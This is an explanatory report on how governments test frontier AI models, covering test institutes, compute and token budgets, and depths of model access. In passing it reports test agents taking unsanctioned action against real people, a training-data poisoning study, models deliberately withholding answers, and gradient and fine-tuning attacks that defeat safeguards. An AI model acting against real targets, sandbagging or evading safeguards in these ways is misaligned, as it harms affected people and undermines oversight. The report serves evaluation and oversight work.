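# Government access to compute and models for testing frontier AI

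## What does a government need in order to test a frontier model itself?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The few companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2023 governments began to want their own tests. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that AI firms could not mark their own homework. That November, the United Kingdom and the United States each set up a public body to test models.

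The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It was called CAISI until October 2026, and its earlier publications appear under that name. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. France has a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, and Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea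 and Australia also have institutes.

### Training a model and running it

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The developer trains the model by running it on an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusting the weights until it predicts text well. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, usually called GPUs.

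Once training ends, the weights can stay unchanged, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines. Running the model takes far less computation than training it, but every use requires additional computation. The model reads and writes in tokens, small units of text often shorter than a word, and each token takes some computation to process. Compute is the general term for this processing power, which people measure in operations, money, or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

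Some developers publish their model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights secret and let customers use the model only through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, also distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the user interface, the safety filters and anything else the developer has added. A tester may get very different results from the same model depending on whether its filters are on.

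### One test, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. One common kind is "capture the flag", a game borrowed from computer security in which the tester hides a short string of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the model has to find it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the institute used this format extensively, partly because software can score it by checking whether the model produced the flag.

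The model works here as an agent, meaning it takes actions over many steps instead of answering once. The tester first creates a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds the target and some tools. A control program then sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The control program runs the command in the sandbox and sends the output back to the model as text. This repeats until the model finds the flag or reaches its token budget, the most tokens the tester allows for one attempt.

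AISI's own control program, Inspect, is free for anyone to use and runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect separates where the model runs from where its commands take effect. The model can therefore run in a company's data centre while the sandbox runs on a government server.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Chinese company. One of the assessment's benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 70%. Each attempt had a budget of a million tokens, weighted so that text the model reads counts for less than text it writes.

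Other methods depend more on people. In expert red teaming, specialists spend days trying to get a model to give harmful help. In an uplift study, volunteers attempt a task with and without AI to measure how much the model helps.

### The four requirements

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses the term "evaluation infrastructure" for the three things a tester needs: compute, access to the model, and institutions. For a government, it helps to divide these needs slightly differently, into a model to test, compute to run it, a secure place to run it, and the right to act on the result or publish it.

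A government needs a version of the model that suits what it is testing. If a filter blocks a question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the filter works but not what the model knows. For this reason, when CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards off. It tested safeguards on the versions the public gets, with the filters on. AISI asked developers for more access than that, including a version trained only to be helpful and the means to train the model further.

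The government also needs enough time with the model. AISI sorted its tests into three tiers. Automated checks take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. The standard tier, which includes some manual work, takes one to two weeks. The third tier, with full red teaming and possibly uplift studies, takes several weeks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators still tend to get only days. That is enough time for the automated checks and perhaps little else.

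Testing requires compute to run both the model and the sandboxes. A government that uses the model through an API needs machines only for the sandboxes, and pays for the model by the token if the developer charges. A government that hosts the model also needs the chips to run it. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to building a testing operation released in June 2026, lists further needs that outsiders seldom see, such as a way to manage and audit researchers' calls to model providers.

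A government tester needs security that protects the outside world, the developer and the findings. AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that in July 2026, agents in a cyber test with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute then began to tighten its network controls and monitoring. To protect developers, whose unreleased models are trade secrets, AISI gives each company and each pre-release test a code name and limits information to named staff. Findings need protection because a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model is itself dangerous. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure among the risks of outside access, and found that developers restrict access because of them.

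The last requirement is the legal and political authority to act on the results. A government may learn that a model is dangerous but have no power to delay its release, or no right to tell the public. The AI Office can demand corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, while CAISSI works by voluntary agreement. AISI judged the science too young for its tests to certify any model as safe. It saw the tests as useful for checking companies' claims, helping developers improve their safeguards and keeping ministers informed.

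### Whose machines

A government can test a model in three main ways. In the first, the developer keeps the model on machines it controls and the government queries it through an API. In the second, the government rents chips from a cloud company, loads the weights and runs the model itself. In the third, it does the same on chips it owns.

| | Developer's interface | Rented cloud machines | State-owned machines |
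|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the weights during the test | Developer | Government | Government |
| Runs the chips | Developer or its cloud supplier | Cloud company | Public body or university |
| Sets the version, filters and settings | Developer, sometimes at the tester's request | Government | Government |
| Could record the test questions | Developer | Government, on hardware the cloud company owns | Government |
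| Could cut off the test | Developer | Cloud company | Government |
| Models within reach | Any that the developer offers | Open-weight; closed only if the developer hands over a copy | Open-weight; closed only if the developer hands over a copy |

CAISI used the first two in the GLM-5.2 assessment. It queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based APIs. It downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It avoided the Chinese developers' APIs and warned that tests run through them might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The operator of an API can add a filter or serve a compressed copy of the model, and the tester sees only the replies.

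The operator may also keep the test questions. A developer that stored them could, in principle, train its next model on them and spoil the test, so AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its work. The tester may have no way to check that a developer is honoring such a guarantee.

Self-hosting removes that worry but makes the government responsible for setting up the model correctly, and a wrong setting can make a good model look poor. For GLM-5.2, CAISI chose the numerical precision of the compressed form that Z.ai itself seemed to serve to users. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to show that its set-up was sound. Renting computers also leaves the government dependent on the cloud company, which may have a stake in the results. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, and CAISI announced in May 2026 that it would test models from Google DeepMind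 and Microsoft under new agreements.

A government that owns its computing hardware does not have to rent it from a provider. The clearest example is Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million publicly funded supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025. But owning the chips does not give a government access to model weights, and the strongest models are closed. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and that its overall ability was level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. A government that could test only open-weight models would therefore have been testing abilities that a closed model had reached about six months earlier.

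Outside testers usually reach frontier models through the developer's interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes most outside evaluations to date as tests of model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) through an API. But the agreements that CAISI announced in May also allow for testing in classified environments, which suggests that a closed model can run outside the developer's ordinary service if the developer consents.

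### Testing a model and studying one

Everything described so far is testing, in which the government measures a finished model. Studying models means doing research that trains them, alters them or examines their internals to see how they work. Arguments for public compute often include both, though testing and studying require different equipment.

Studying a model can require control over its training, which querying a finished product doesn't provide. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two projects that needed this control. In one, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much malicious text an attacker would have to add to a model's training data to plant a hidden weakness. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. In the other, Geodesic Research and AISI tested whether stories about badly behaved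 AI make a model behave worse. They trained models from scratch on different mixes of text and found that such stories did lead to deception and power-seeking. Synthetic text about well-behaved AI had a strong opposite effect, even at a share of just 0.1%.

Such work needs weights that the researchers are allowed to change and a large block of GPU time. Other projects on Isambard-AI show how much GPU time research can take. A group that trained more than 600 financial forecasting models used 50,000 GPU-hours, and one building language models for Welsh, Irish and other languages of the British Isles has used over 500,000. Adapting an existing weather model to British air pollution took 384 GPU-hours, or eight GPUs for two days.

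The compute needed for testing is proportional to the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the tokens each attempt may use. Demand comes in bursts, often just before a release, and a government can buy much of what it needs by the token. A supercomputer already full of researchers' jobs may be of little help during a burst. But even a generous token allowance from a developer would not have let Geodesic train anything. Some testing also involves training. Testers fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task, to find out what a determined criminal could get from it. This requires either the weights or a special service from the developer.

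### Degrees of independence

Almost every public testing body describes its work as independent. AISI based this claim on having no conflicts of interest and being free to choose which risks to examine. Those conditions help, but a tester with no financial stake can still rely on the developer for nearly everything else. A more useful measure is how much the result depends on the developer's choices. A developer may be able to refuse the test, pick the model version, see the questions, shorten the testing time or block publication. The more of these powers it holds, the less independent the test is, though few tests are completely independent or completely dependent.

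CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 ranks high by this measure. The centre could download the weights without anyone's permission, ran them on servers it controlled, included benchmarks it keeps private and published the results. Its figures for the American models in the same document rank lower because each company had to agree to switch off the safeguards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published scores for its V4 Pro model that put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI ran the model itself in April 2026, using a set of benchmarks it had fixed beforehand, some of them non-public, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

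Deeper access often makes an evaluator more dependent on the company being evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines an audit as outside assessment based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and for a closed model that access usually depends on the company's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes have already begun over what those evaluators may publish, and concludes that outside evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. An evaluator working inside a laboratory may learn far more than one using an API but be less free to disclose it.

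A tester that is independent of the company can still have a stake in the result. CAISI's published duties include assessing "adversary" AI systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards, so its finding that a Chinese model trails American ones suits the government it works for. Choosing the benchmarks in advance partly guarded against suspicion of bias. Using open weights and public benchmarks also helps, because anyone with enough chips can repeat that part of the test.

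## How much compute does one reliable test use?

The compute a test uses depends on the number of tasks, the attempts at each task and the tokens per attempt. Testers repeat each task because a model may solve it once and fail the next time. They set the token limit largely by custom, and the usual limits are rising fast. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the research group Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 tokens per attempt in spring 2025 to a million by that November (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper from AISI). By August 2026, some frontier evaluations needed hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

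These totals include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, so the total grows quickly even when the model writes little. In McFadyen and colleagues' set-up, whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. This technique, called compaction, lets a run continue beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent whose record stayed near 130,000 tokens would use 50 million tokens in fewer than 400 steps.

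### Fifty million tokens for one attempt

For years, a larger token budget seldom changed the result of a test, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake. AISI and the security firm Irregular checked whether this was still true of newer models and published their findings in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

AISI and Irregular each ran frontier models on part of their own private collections of hacking tasks. Some of the models were released before November 2025 and others during that month. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, and Irregular limited each to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round in which the agent acts and sees the result. Both used some form of compaction. They found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in the field.

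About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a set of 80 tasks, a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded six or seven of these as beyond the model's ability. Older models also gained from the larger budget, but by less.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. Another 5 points would require 100 million tokens per attempt, and the next 5 would require 200 million, with no obvious budget at which to stop.

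AISI cautioned that it had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the true success rate precisely at any particular budget. It also could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, the control program around the model.

### What a whole test costs

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for its easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and a few approached $100.

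A government that tests one model on 80 tasks of this kind, with ten attempts at each, would need 800 runs. At $10 a run, the test would cost $8,000. Even if every run cost as much as AISI's most expensive one, the total would be under $48,000. The 800 runs would use at most 40 billion tokens.

The $10 figure is the average cost of a run capped at 50 million tokens, not the price of 50 million tokens. A run costs less if it ends early, for example when the model captures the flag. Dividing $10 by 50 million gives 20 cents per million tokens, which would badly underestimate the bill for a difficult set of tasks on which most attempts fail and many continue to the limit. If AISI's most expensive run used its whole allowance, its tokens cost up to $1.20 per million. A test made up mainly of such runs would cost much closer to $48,000 than to $8,000, and using a model with different prices would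 change both totals.

Ten attempts per task are enough to estimate a model's average score across the tasks, but they give only a rough estimate of its score on a single task. For a task that the model solves half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. For the average over all 800 runs, it is below 2 points for that fixed set of tasks.

Rare successes take more attempts to detect. If a model can carry out a particular attack 5% of the time, ten attempts have only about a 40% chance of showing it at all. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it would need 59 attempts. Repeating all 80 tasks that often would take 4,720 runs and cost about $47,000 at the average price. AISI points out that a single rare success can be exactly what a safety test is looking for. A government need not repeat every task so often, and software can stop the repeats once an estimate is precise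 enough, but the tasks with the most serious consequences may deserve the extra attempts.

Testing more models also costs more. Developers may submit more than one version before a release, and AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Larger exercises also cost more per attempt. AISI's The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for an attempt of up to 100 million tokens, with five to ten attempts per model. All these figures exclude the cost of the staff who write the tasks and read the results.

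Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget.

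That low point is a good guide to what a cost-conscious attacker would spend, but it can be well below the budget at which a model stops improving. In AISI's illustration, if every attempt used its full allowance, a success would use 40 million tokens on average at the 2-million-token budget and about 167 million at the 50-million-token budget. But the model is six times as likely to succeed on any given attempt with the larger budget. A government worried about a hostile state, which may care little about cost, would want to test with budgets above that low point.

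### Beyond hacking

The March study covered only cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. AISI argues that a model's ability is best described by a capability curve, which plots the model's score against the compute it is allowed to use on each task. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

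McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper supplies much of the data, drew the curves from runs with a single high limit. For each run they noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its final credited score. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is

S(t) = (number of runs solved within t tokens) / (total number of runs)

A tester can therefore do one set of long runs and read off the results for every smaller budget. This method assumes that a model works the same way whether its budget is large or small, which is only roughly true. METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, has seen some models' scores jump near the end of their budgets because a reminder prompted them to submit an answer.

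Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands into a computer) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing or extending real software). Performance rose by about 22% on maths and academic tasks. Among these, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) had a limit of 5 million tokens.

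McFadyen and colleagues instead started their comparison from the largest budget that published tests commonly allow. Their results, averaged over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, show how much a tester loses by staying within that budget.

| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 |
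| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on software are consistent with the 25% that AISI reported, because most of the improvement came below the budgets that generous testers already allow. A tester who stopped at a million tokens would miss that improvement, and one who already allowed 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro would gain almost nothing by raising the limit to 30 million.

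The gains on the mathematics and academic benchmarks are large but uncertain, because they varied between models by almost as much as the average gain and the FrontierMath figure depends on only 12 problems. Some of the improvement came from extra guesses. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it was not. An attacker trying to break into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, but someone following a model's advice on chemistry may not.

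On HealthBench, by contrast, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, every model reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the vastly larger budget added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the plateau comes from the subject, the grading or their scaffold. A test of medical or biological knowledge may therefore need only a tiny fraction of the compute of a hacking test, though some biological tasks may not resemble HealthBench.

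Test results also depend on how the tester divides a given amount of compute. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens use about as much compute as one of 50 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the compute ten ways raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and the software benchmarks, where the agent works in a computer environment over many steps, splitting added only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total was close to the maximum tested. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

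*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) looked at the same choice over a wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, on four benchmarks. Agents kept improving throughout, but eventually so slowly that starting afresh brought more improvement than continuing. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, likewise observes that single attempts typically level off, and that a larger number of shorter attempts can match one long run. A prudent tester would use both long runs and repeated attempts, because a long task may need 30 million tokens before any attempt can succeed, and a run that goes wrong early may never recover.

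### Longer tasks need more tokens

The July study also offers a way to estimate in advance how many tokens a task will need. AISI plotted tasks by how long a skilled human takes over them and by the fewest tokens with which any observed agent had solved them. It used 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The points followed a power law, a relationship of the form

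tokens = k × (human time)^a

where k is a constant and the exponent a lies between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI agents now use more compute. They may be completing larger jobs, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be spending more on jobs of the same size, relative to what a person would cost. The power law concerns the size of the job. It suggests that part of the growth in testing costs is unavoidable, because a government can only find out whether a model can do a week's work by giving it that much work to do.

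AISI's round numbers are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise faster than the fitted exponent predicts. If an hour-long task takes 3 million tokens, an exponent of 1 gives 120 million for a 40-hour week, and an exponent of 0.7 gives about 40 million. Token use also varies across actual long tasks. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On Epoch's MirrorCode, where the model rebuilds an existing program from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

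This spread greatly affects a test's budget. At $1.20 per million tokens, an attempt that used 40 million tokens would cost about $48, and one that used a billion would cost $1,200. Ten attempts at one billion-token task would cost $12,000, more than the whole 80-task test would cost at AISI's average price.

The trend is less reliable for single tasks than for large groups of them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest rank correlation (Kendall's tau of 0.32) between token use and human ratings of difficulty on 500 software tasks. Nearly 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. That study covered a much narrower range of task lengths, so its weak correlation is compatible with a clear trend from minutes to days. AISI's plot can also include only tasks that some agent has solved, and it records the successful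 attempt that used the fewest tokens, so a reliable test needs a token budget well above the line.

### How a small budget misleads

A fixed token limit cuts off long tasks first because they need the most tokens, while the model still gets a full attempt at short ones. Its failures then cluster among the longest tasks. The same pattern would appear if the model lacked the skill for those tasks, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

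The effect is clearest in the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent should complete with a given probability. METR usually reports it for a 50% chance of success, but AISI used a stricter 80% for its cyber tasks. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, with the same model and tasks. An official who saw only the lower figure might greatly underestimate how much hacking the model could do.

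The number of tokens is not the only limit on the models. The budget rose 20-fold, but the horizon rose only about 7-fold. Under the power law, 20 times the tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The shortfall suggests that many of the longer runs at 50 million tokens fail for other reasons, or that completing a long task reliably takes far more compute than completing it once.

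A low token limit also hides progress between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. Those gains show up fully only when the budget is large. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the corresponding doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. Over a year, doubling every 80 days would multiply the horizon by about 24, and doubling every 45 days would multiply it by about 280. A government that planned its defences around the slower rate could be badly unprepared.

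Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests why newer models respond so well to extra compute. With earlier models, extra compute helped only up to the largest amount the model had used on a task during training. Some recent models keep improving beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. This makes dangerous abilities harder to test for, because testers can no longer treat the amounts used in training as an upper limit on the compute a test needs. Tillman expects developers to get better at producing compute extrapolation.

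Readers of published scores often cannot tell whether the budget was adequate. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that described runs of the benchmarks in their study, including developers' own model reports, and 42 of them gave no token limit. Even disclosed limits may be hard to compare. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens in its GLM-5.2 assessment, which permits more usage than one million of AISI's unweighted tokens, but the published figure does not show how much more. Both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 might have scored higher with a budget like AISI's.

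### Where more tokens made little difference

METR's results on software tasks are the best evidence that very large token budgets are sometimes wasted. METR allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, but the model benefited only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that raising the budget for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its estimated time horizon.

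Whether a model benefits from more tokens seems to depend at least as much on the kind of task as on the model's age. Both of these models date from November 2025, but Opus 4.5 was also among the ten models that AISI ran on its capture-the-flag tasks, and its success rate there was still rising at 50 million tokens. Breaking into a system often involves trying many approaches until one works, while persistence may help less in software jobs. Differences between AISI's and METR's scaffolds could also explain part of the gap.

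The claim that success was "still rising" also needs care, because it rests on a low threshold. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as rising if its slope at the end of the tested range was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's suite had 71 tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 runs per model, so two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would have been enough to meet this threshold. The 8% of tasks that were solved only after 10 million tokens are stronger evidence that the larger budget matters.

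*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined. It also reports that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. This suggests that testers can reach a point where more tokens add little, but that point may change with each new generation of models. AISI now tests at several budgets to find it.

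METR's results may not carry over to longer work either. At the time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and 5 million tokens may well be enough for most tasks of that length. The Last Ones, which takes roughly 20 hours of expert work, required a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

Time horizons have another weakness that no token budget can fix. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore rise sharply between two and 30 minutes without the model becoming much more capable.

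The choice of tasks introduces even more uncertainty. Even with its 32-million-token allowance, METR could only say that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was probably between 75 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the central estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Because much of the uncertainty came from the selection of tasks, METR could have narrowed the range more by writing new tasks than by buying more tokens.

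## How deep must access to the model go?

In the experiments with token budgets, testers sent text to a model and scored its output. This is called black-box access, because the testers can't see inside the model. White-box access lets them inspect and alter its internal workings, and grey-box access covers the arrangements in between. Researchers disagree about where the boundaries lie. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts any further training of the model as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues) counts the simpler kinds as grey-box. Describing what a tester can do at each step is clearer than relying on these labels.

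### From the public product to the training records

The shallowest access is the product that customers use. With it, a tester can find out how easily an ordinary user could get harmful help and whether the filters catch known tricks. But the filters stay on, and the developer's limits on customer requests may leave the tester with too few results for reliable statistics. The test also comes too late to influence the release.

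A developer can instead offer an interface with the safeguards removed. Some safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that scan the text going in and out, and the developer can switch these off. Refusals come from the model's own training, so removing them takes a different version of the model, usually called "helpful-only", that never had that part of the training. AISI asked developers for this version alongside the one meant for release, so that it could judge both the full risk and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A low score from a helpful-only model may still mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester has not found the prompts that bring it out.

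The model's written reasoning can help testers tell deliberate failures from mistakes. Many recent models reason in text before they answer, but customers may see only a summary. The full text may show that the model had the correct answer and withheld it, or that it misread the question. But Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations often don't reflect how they reached their answers, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

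Testers who can see a model's output probabilities need far fewer queries for some measurements. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose it would choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who samples 100 answers gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, but one who sees the probabilities can read off the 30% from a single query. Seeing the probabilities helps much less in tests of agents, because the model still has to generate the thousands of tokens of work that determine whether it succeeds.

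Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that prompting does not. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight published methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover it with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal states.

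The original model answered 70% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the knowledge-removal method with the best overall score was applied, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised this to only 28%, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo leading removal methods within 16 steps. Fine-tuning also generally recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attacks, so it gives a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) might achieve.

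If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the tester sends examples and gets access to the altered model. The developer may filter the examples or restrict the training method, and the tester doesn't see what changed inside the model.

A tester who has the model's weights can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The tester can also calculate gradients, which show how the output would shift if any of those numbers changed slightly. Gradients let software search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, whereas a black-box tester mostly has to guess. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open-weight model and trying the results on the closed ones. Testers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations to detect something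 such as deception. But nobody can yet determine all of a large model's abilities from its weights, and the weights do not show what decisions went into making it.

Documents about training, including the training data, the code and the developer's own test results, can tell a tester where to look, for example if the data contained a lot of dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. Outside researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Internal test results also help outsiders check their own work. OpenAI, for example, once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

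A government can learn little from documents about how the finished model behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. A government would therefore want access to the model as well as documents.

### The argument over black-box testing

By early 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models had used black-box access and a limited set of documents. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that this was not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a model has so many possible inputs. Che and colleagues later noted that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of them, so finding no failures is weak evidence that the model has none.

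Casper and colleagues also argued that black-box results depend heavily on which questions the tester thinks to ask. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Even when a black-box test finds a problem, it gives few clues to the cause.

Their example of what white-box access adds concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model panders to conservative and liberal users. A black-box tester can look for pandering in many conversations, while a white-box tester can check whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations which side the user is on. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, and this conclusion extends to conversations the tester never tried.

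Cen and Alur replied that auditors should always have at least black-box access. Querying a model shows how it actually behaves, which its training data and code can only suggest. Black-box tests also expose few trade secrets and let testers try situations that have not yet arisen in real use. The same test can work on many models, even after a developer has redesigned its system. An AI system is also far easier to test than, for example, a company's human recruiters, because it can answer the same question thousands of times. Recruiters might also change their answers because they know about the audit.

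Black-box access is sometimes insufficient because an auditor cannot use it to determine what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. One proposal for deciding how much more access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Presuming that a system complies with the rules until the evidence shows otherwise gives the developer a reason to disclose as little as possible, while presuming that it does not comply gives the developer a reason to disclose more. A government that sets the rules for release could therefore presume noncompliance to obtain access that developers would otherwise withhold.

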